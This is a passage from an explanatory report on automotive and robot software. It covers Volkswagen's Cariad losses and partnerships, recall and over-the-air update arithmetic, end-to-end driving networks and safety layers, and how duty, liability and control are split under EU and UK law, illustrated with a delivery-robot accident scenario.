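Stopford reports that Cariad lost €1.32 billion in 2021, and Hospodářské noviny's *Další miliardová investice vniveč?* ("Another billion-euro investment wasted?") puts its losses from 2022 to 2025 at about €9 billion more. Cariad was still losing money after the delayed cars had gone on sale, with an operating loss of €2.18 billion in 2025, according to Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025*.

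Volkswagen then turned to partners. It plans to invest up to $5.8 billion in Rivian and a joint venture between the two companies. Before the deal became public, Volkswagen took disguised Audi prototypes to Rivian's engineers in California without involving Cariad. Within weeks, the engineers had replaced many of the cars' control units with zone computers, each of which runs everything in one area of the car instead of one function. Industriemagazin reports that the system worked the first time Volkswagen's new chief executive, Oliver Blume, tried it. Turning a successful demonstration into a safe production car still takes much more work, and the first Volkswagen with this technology is not due until 2027.

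Bosch is developing driver assistance with Cariad, and the Chinese carmaker XPeng has helped Volkswagen develop a separate architecture for China. Cariad's main task is now to set standards and fit other companies' software together. Volkswagen wants to control the interfaces and be able to replace a partner without redesigning the car. It has also negotiated the right to look inside an AI model from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, so a carmaker can sometimes get by contract the kind of access it would have to its own software.

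However, the partnerships divide the software by region. Volkswagen cannot simply use its Chinese system in Europe, where the rules on data and vehicle approval are different, so its engineers will have to justify the safety of each version separately. The division may not last. Industriemagazin's *VW hat Milliarden in Rivian investiert* ("VW has invested billions in Rivian") describes software from China as a possible rival to Rivian's in Volkswagen's European cars.

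Tesla and Rivian have written their own software, so Cariad's history doesn't prove that a carmaker can't. But they started with a few models and no existing suppliers to replace, while Cariad had to serve several established brands. Other carmakers also had trouble. Volvo, for example, delayed its EX30 and EX90, then sold them with bugs and missing features, according to InsideEVs.

### Evidence about safety

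Ford's and Volkswagen's experiences show how in-house software affects costs and schedules, but not whether it prevents injuries. The advantages Omari claims for Ford's new system are lower cost, better training data and easier upgrades. Volkswagen's delays do not show that in-house software is dangerous, since holding back unfinished software may protect customers.

Recall rates would be an imperfect measure of safety. A recall is cheap for a carmaker that can repair its cars by wireless update, so it may announce more recalls than a carmaker that has to pay dealers for the work. Many recalls also have nothing to do with software. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* calls evidence on the operational causes of recalls "almost nonexistent". It identifies the variety of products, the variety within each plant and how fully a plant uses its capacity as causes of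 manufacturing recalls. *Global sourcing and quality recalls* (2014) examines whether outsourcing is related to recalls, but it covers sourcing in general and predates both Cariad and the Fathom.

There is evidence that keeping control of important components helps a carmaker survive. Reliable Plant's *Outsourcing may lead to failure in tough times... and even in good* describes a study of more than 100 American carmakers between 1917 and 1931. The researchers concluded that companies are more likely to fail if they lack enough control over specialised components that set their products apart or depend closely on other parts. But a company can survive while selling dangerous cars. One researcher said that nobody could repeat the study today because too few American carmakers remain.

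A comparison of injuries would have the same problem. Tesla's cars differ from Ford's in age, weight, price and drivers, as well as in who wrote the software. With so few companies to compare, researchers could hardly separate the effects of these differences.

The case for faster repairs is stronger, at least in principle. Suppose 100,000 cars have a dangerous fault and the repair is ready. Dealers repair 70,000 of them at a steady rate over 180 days, and the other owners never bring their cars in. In the first year, the number of days that cars spend with the fault is

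70,000 × 90 + 30,000 × 365 ≈ 17 million

If a wireless update instead reaches 95,000 cars after an average of five days, the total is

95,000 × 5 + 5,000 × 365 = 2.3 million

These shares are invented, but they are close to those on the website AutoSoftToday, which lists completion rates of 60 to 80 percent for recalls in recent years and 95 percent or more for wireless ones. The page has no named author, so its figures need to be checked against a better source.

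Most of this gain comes from sending updates wirelessly, which a carmaker can also do with a supplier's code. Field says that Ford had delivered more than 63 million wireless updates by spring 2025, when its cars still contained many suppliers' modules.

Owning the software matters more while a repair is being written than after it is ready. If a supplier takes 50 days longer than an in-house team to write the repair, the 100,000 cars spend a combined 5 million more days with the fault. Hurd lists delay among the drawbacks of Ford's reliance on suppliers but does not measure it. However, one faulty update to a shared codebase can affect many models, and Volkswagen intended Cariad's codebase for up to 40 million vehicles.

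### Driving with a single trained network

A company that owns all its driving software can remove many of the interfaces between its parts. In the conventional design, one program turns the camera images into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead walking left at 1.4 metres per second. Another program predicts where each object will go, and a third plans a path. Engineers have to decide what each program passes to the next.

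An end-to-end network replaces all three programs and usually learns by imitating recordings of people driving. The developers do not have to decide which facts about a pedestrian belong on the list.

An end-to-end network can make the car drive better. A list that contains only a pedestrian's position and speed omits that she is looking at her phone, but a network that uses the whole image may learn to slow down for her. Hand-written connections can also contain mistakes. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. An end-to-end network would not contain that rule, though it might learn equally bad behavior that would be harder to find.

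Engineers can also use the interfaces for testing. In the braking example, the planner had to send a command within 0.30 seconds of receiving a detection. An engineer could send the planner a simulated detection of a pedestrian at 25 metres and measure the response time without using a camera. If one network handles both detection and planning, the engineer has no separate detection to supply. A slow response to a test image might mean that the network recognised the pedestrian late, or that it recognised her immediately but delayed the command.

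*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) raised this objection. The standard assumes that engineers divide software into stable components and check each against its specification. The paper argued that in an end-to-end network, the separate unit "no longer exists". Researchers may be able to find a part of the network that responds to pedestrians, but training produced that part and slightly different training data could rearrange it, so a test of it might not apply to the next version. The paper also cited research showing that an end-to-end network sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a design with separate components.

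"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components, with ordinary programs connecting them. This would make the car easier to analyse, but each component would still be hard to check. Of the 34 techniques the standard listed for developing individual units of software, about 40 percent did not apply to learned components at all. For example, the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network.

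Salay and colleagues wrote about the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262. The industry now has separate documents for AI and for dangers that arise without a fault, so the conflict with the standard matters less than it did in 2017. The missing test point is still a problem, because it comes from the design of the network. Developers can train the network to report pedestrians as well as drive, and compare its reports with labelled images. But the network might report a pedestrian correctly and still steer towards them, because nothing forces its steering to depend on the report.

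### Adding a conventional safety layer

Engineers can restore some of what they lose by putting a conventional program between the network and the controls. Salay and colleagues describe one version, a "safety envelope", in which engineers define a set of behaviours known to be safe and the network can select only from that set. As in the Simplex design, they do not have to explain how the network selects a behaviour.

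Suppose the safety layer has its own radar, needs 0.40 seconds to apply the brakes, and can slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car needs

13.9 × 0.40 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 19.4 metres

to stop for a stationary obstacle. The layer must therefore start to intervene while the obstacle is at least that far away, even if the network wants to accelerate. As with the drone's geofence, this rule remains valid when the developers retrain the network.

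Engineers can now assign the layer the requirement that the car must stop for a large, stationary obstacle straight ahead, but not the requirement that it must slow down where children may run out between parked cars. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, the layer will brake, but it cannot stop a car travelling at 50 km/h in time. To avoid the collision, a driver or a network would have had to slow down earlier.

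The layer also cannot rely on the main system for a list of nearby people, because an end-to-end network may not produce one. If the layer has to recognise people itself, it will probably need its own learned component, as well as the interfaces that the single network removed.

Retraining also puts earlier road tests out of date, which makes it harder for a company to improve its cars continuously. Levin reports that Ford plans to train what it calls a "large driving model" on data from Fathoms on the road, though Ford's term does not necessarily mean a single network from camera to steering. Each improved version will need new evidence that it hasn't become worse at something else.

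### Interfaces inside one company

A carmaker that writes all its software still divides the work among teams. Ford acknowledges in Jalopnik's *How Ford's Bounty Hunters And F1 Engineers Are Improving Efficiency* that engineers in traditional car companies can be "siloed" in departments that match their components. The aerodynamics team wants a low roof to reduce drag, the team responsible for passenger space wants a high one, and neither may know how much its preference hurts the other's goal.

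Ford gave the teams working on its new electric pickup a common measure. Raising the roof by 1 millimetre would add $1.30 to the battery cost or reduce range by 0.055 miles. Safety engineers could do something similar with braking delays. At 50 km/h, every hundredth of a second of delay adds 14 centimetres to the stopping distance, so the camera and planner teams could compare the effects of their decisions. But a common measure works only for effects that somebody has thought to include. Boeing's Starliner flight went wrong partly because of an outdated emulator from another Boeing programme.

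Using fewer computers may create new interactions between programs, because programs that share a processor can delay each other and will all stop if it fails. Counting modules therefore overstates how much simpler the software has become.

A system built in-house still contains parts from other companies. Levin reports that Ford designed the chips for its new BlueCruise with outside partners and worked with suppliers on camera lenses and sensors. Most companies also use open-source packages written by others, which they may modify. If a processor Ford buys makes occasional calculation errors, Ford can work around them in software but cannot correct the processor's design.

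An outside supplier can also be a useful critic. A brake supplier that has worked with ten carmakers may recognise a dangerous assumption that an eleventh has overlooked, and it can refuse to promise what it cannot deliver. Inside one company, the same executive may be responsible for the launch date, the software and the safety tests. Uber controlled the automated driving software in Tempe and still weakened its own safeguards. But a supplier that depends on one carmaker for most of its income may also keep quiet, and a company can give its own safety team the authority to stop a launch.

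Ownership removes the barriers created by contracts and secrecy. A company can read the code it wrote, change it without buying permission, and refuse an update until it has tested the whole product. It can use all the data its cars collect, subject to privacy law, and keep an old version running for as long as it can maintain it. These powers largely answer the fourth premise for the software the company owns. But they don't help engineers define a pedestrian, and someone still has to split the requirement for the whole car into pieces and check that they fit together.

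The pharmacy could write its own application and answer filter, but it could hardly afford to develop a leading general-purpose model.

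## Legal responsibility when control is divided

The law can hold one company liable for a whole product, even if that company neither wrote nor controls all of the product's software. An injured person would then not have to find out which of 150 suppliers made the mistake, and the company that has to pay would have a reason to prevent future accidents.

Whether this works depends on three things that people often confuse:

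- A duty to prevent harm obliges a company to take precautions. An authority can punish the company for neglecting them even if nobody gets hurt.
- Liability obliges a company to compensate someone who has been hurt. Under some laws it applies even if the company was careful.
- Power is the practical ability to prevent the harm, for example by testing an update or blocking it.

A party can have liability or a duty without having control. A car's insurer has liability, for example, but it has no duty to maintain the brakes and no control over them. In July 2024, British GP practices had duties to their patients but could not refuse the CrowdStrike file that crashed their computers.

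### A robot that misjudges a pedestrian

Suppose a manufacturer in the EU starts selling delivery robots to a supermarket chain in January 2028. The robots travel along pavements at walking pace and normally stop 1.5 metres from anyone in their way. On a crowded pavement they would hardly ever move, so the manufacturer lets them pass within 0.3 metres of anyone standing still. A general-purpose AI model running on its developer's servers uses the camera images to determine who is standing still.

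On 1 September 2028, the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The new version is better at most tasks, but it more often classifies people leaning on a walking stick as standing still when they are about to move. Eleven days later, a robot passes close to a man with a stick just as he steps forward. He falls and breaks his hip.

All three companies could have prevented this. The maker chose the 0.3 metres, the developer changed the model, and the supermarket sent the robots out at the busiest time of day.

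### Duties before the accident

The EU's AI Act places most of its safety duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency calls. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

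If a health technology firm adapts a general-purpose chatbot to decide which callers need an ambulance (the earlier example), the firm becomes the provider. The chatbot's maker then has to supply technical documentation, explain the chatbot's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the firm access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, which might take only a sentence in its standard terms.

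Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, and the European Commission's *Recital 89* page encourages their developers to publish documentation instead. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model therefore still needs a written agreement with each provider that uses it in a high-risk system, although the developer may not know who those providers are.

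The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) strengthened these rules and postponed them. It added AI models by name to the list of components and let authorities fine companies that do not cooperate. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), but the duties for high-risk systems start later:

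- The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as sorting emergency calls.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.
- A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Companies will probably argue about whether a new version of a hosted model is a significant change to the design of the product that uses it.

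The robot maker probably cannot rely on Article 25. Its robots probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, and Article 25 is not among them. (The EU's rules for cars and aircraft were already in that part, so a carmaker's agreements with its suppliers under ISO 26262 are not based on Article 25 either.) The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to include Article 25's written agreements. The robot maker may therefore have to manage the risks of the model without any statutory right to an agreement with its developer.

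Article 53 of the AI Act is more useful to the robot maker. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build products with them. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and developers must keep it up to date. Developers outside the EU have the same duty if they put a model on the EU market, under the scope rule reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

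*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that such information is generic. A developer must document known biases in the training data, for instance, but not how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The robot maker might learn that the model is weak at judging movement from still images, but not that it misjudges people with walking sticks. Article 53 also does not require the developer to announce a new version in advance or keep the old one available.

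From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires the robot maker itself to exercise due diligence when it builds in other companies' components, including open-source ones, so that they do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the problem in its own product. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

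These duties would matter if an attacker had tampered with the model, but here the developer replaced it on purpose and in the normal way. A manufacturer could meet every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act and still sell a robot that walks into people.

### Compensation after the accident

The injured man is in a stronger position than the robot maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether it is installed in a device or runs in the cloud. The man has to show only that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, not that anyone was careless.

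A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how people can be expected to use the product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court also has to consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, within its control. Under the Directive, control includes consenting to another company's updates. The robot maker built its product around a model that the developer was free to replace, so it probably consented to the replacement. The change would then be legally within the robot maker's control, even though the maker could not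 have stopped it in practice.

The model's developer may also be liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective. In that case the man can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can argue later about how to share it. The developer has a defence if the problem lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions. The supermarket did not make the robot and would normally be liable only under national law, for example if it used the robot carelessly. If it had put its own brand on the robots and presented itself as their manufacturer, it would count as one under the Directive.

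Neither the maker nor the developer can use a contract to limit what it owes the man. The table shows how duty, liability and power are divided in this case.

| Company | Duty to prevent harm | Liability to the injured man | Power to prevent the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Sell a safe robot and monitor it after sale | In full, if the robot was defective | Keep 1.5 metres from everyone; test the new model, if it has notice and access |
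| Model developer | Give customers up-to-date information about the model | In full, if a defect in the model made the robot defective | Test the new version on pedestrians; give notice; keep the old version available |
| Supermarket | Use the robots with reasonable care | Under national law, if it was careless | Keep the robots off crowded pavements |

### Proving what went wrong

The man could hardly explain how a neural network misjudged him, and the Directive does not require him to. Once he has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the camera images and the model's outputs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that his account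 is likely to be true. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

The robot maker gets no such help when it tries to recover the money from the developer. It has to show that the model was at fault, and it would like to show that the change of version made the difference. If it has kept the images from the accident, it can send them to both versions 100 times each, since a model may not always give the same answer. Suppose the old version wrongly answers "standing still" 20 times and the new version does so 80 times. The share of the new version's mistakes that the change accounts for is roughly

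(80 − 20)/80 = 75 percent

This would be good evidence against the developer. But if the developer has withdrawn the old version, the maker has only the figure of 80, and the developer can reply that the old version might have done just as badly.

The developer could also argue that the model's answer was correct, because the man may have been standing still when the camera took the picture. At 1.4 metres per second, a robot covers 0.3 metres in about a fifth of a second, and a hosted model usually takes longer than that to answer. The picture was therefore out of date by the time the robot acted on it, and a court might decide that the maker's 0.3-metre rule caused the accident. The model would have met its specification, as the software did in several of the accidents described earlier.

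Even if the maker wins this argument, its contract may leave it paying most of the compensation. Suppose the man receives €200,000, and the developer's standard terms cap its liability to each customer at one year's fees, which are €24,000 for this maker. If national law upholds the cap, the maker pays the other €176,000, although the developer was entirely to blame. Making proof easier helps injured people, but it shifts the hardest questions to a dispute between the companies.

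### One responsible company for each self-driving vehicle

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with duty more directly by requiring a company to become a vehicle's authorised self-driving entity before the government authorises the vehicle to drive itself. This company, which may be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, takes general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test for self-driving. In a passage quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the Act requires the safety principles behind the test to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

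Before granting authorisation, the government must be satisfied that the company has a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to meet its obligations competently. To meet the last condition, the company needs enough control to carry out its duties, so an applicant that cannot explain how it would keep the vehicle safe after a supplier changes a model has a weak case. If an authorised company later fails in its duty, the authorities can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information can also be a crime.

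Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates someone injured while an insured vehicle is driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The injured person does not have to wait while the companies argue about old versions of a model.

This arrangement separates the three elements sensibly, but it has not been tested much yet. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the scheme fully in place in the second half of 2027. The Act does not give the responsible company a right to inspect its suppliers' software or block their updates, so the company must negotiate for those powers. A large carmaker may succeed, but it would be harder for a small company making pavement robots, for which Parliament did not design the scheme.

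### The case against liability without control

Critics object that such rules punish the wrong party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that when regulation puts all the risk on the company using an AI system, that company is liable for risks it cannot "understand or control". Reed and his co-authors cite the view that it makes sense to hold someone accountable only if they have knowledge and control at the same time. Often no company in an AI supply chain has both.

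Misplaced liability is unfair and may also prevent few accidents. If only the robot maker has to pay, the developer loses nothing when it releases a new version without warning. Blycha and colleagues add that companies may avoid AI agents if they face strict liability (liability without fault) but have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They want governments to set up a registry that links AI agents to identified people or companies, mainly because it is often unclear who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

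This objection is weaker for the robot maker than it first appears. Blycha and colleagues explain that courts judging negligence generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. The maker could easily have foreseen that some new version would misjudge somebody, although it could not have foreseen that this one would misjudge people with walking sticks. A company can also often limit how much depends on a component it cannot control, and this maker fully controlled the distance its robots kept from people.

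Courts and regulators have been reluctant to let companies and public authorities blame their software. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the tax authority's argument that it had not discriminated because no human had personally decided to. Both organizations had chosen to rely on systems that harmed people who had not made that choice.

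Supporters of liability also reply that it makes integrators demand the information and rights they lack. A robot maker that may have to pay €200,000 has a good reason to ask for notice of changes, access to old versions and a right to audit the developer.

British finance offers some evidence that this can work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) makes the financial firms it regulates responsible for the services they outsource. A bank has to ensure that its supplier discloses any development that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank and its auditors access to data and premises. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that these rules led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. But the FCA also told banks which terms to obtain, and a supplier that refused would have lost a whole industry of wealthy customers. Reed and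 his co-authors still expect developers to resist making promises about AI that acts on its own, because its behaviour is so hard to predict.

Liability can also discourage a company from monitoring its product closely, because monitoring produces evidence that opponents may use in court. The Product Liability Directive reduces this temptation by penalising companies that withhold evidence, but it cannot make them disclose records they never made. Separate duties to keep logs and monitor products after sale are therefore a useful addition to liability.

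### When a small buyer faces a large supplier

A small buyer may know exactly what to ask for and still not get it. Suppose it would cost the developer €50,000 a year to give six months' notice of every change and keep the old version running in the meantime. The robot maker expects this to save it €20,000 a year in accidents and disputes, so it would lose money by paying €50,000. The developer will not do it for free to keep a customer worth €24,000 a year. The developer has little reason to agree unless the maker can pay the full cost, however much liability the law puts on the maker for accidents like the one in September.

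The refusal may still be bad for customers as a group. If the notice period saved each of 100 customers €20,000 a year, it would be worth €2 million a year in total, or 40 times its cost. But each customer would prefer the others to pay for it. Individual bargaining does not solve this problem, but a rule or standard contract that applied to all customers would.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to make an agreement. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, finds that the law leaves much of the agreement's content open. The agreement has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and enable the provider to comply with the Act, but the law does not list the documents, tests or notice periods that this requires. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms, but companies will not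 have to use them.

The buyer may not have a contract with the company that holds the information. Schnurr describes a provider that gets a model through a cloud company and has an agreement only with the cloud company. An AI agent may also choose an online service, such as a search engine, while it is running. The operator of that service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, so it is unlikely to have a written agreement with the system's provider.

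Schnurr warns that stricter duties could also lead suppliers to stop offering components for high-risk uses if the obligations seem uncertain or excessive, and that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and large technology companies have an interest in lighter obligations. The concern is still plausible, since a developer with thousands of customers loses little by turning away a few that need special treatment. Banning high-risk uses in its terms would also be cheaper than testing the model for each one.

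Legislators can instead put a duty directly on the supplier that has the power. Under Britain's rules for critical third parties, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its resilience every year, take part in tests of disruptive scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicts that the major AI developers will become candidates for designation once financial firms depend heavily on their models.

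Such duties do not depend on any one customer's bargaining power, but they require a regulator with enough expertise to judge the supplier's work. A foreign government may also object to British rules for its companies, and a developer that sells worldwide could face conflicting requirements. The British rules were written to protect the financial system, so they would not require the developer to test a new model on pedestrians with walking sticks.
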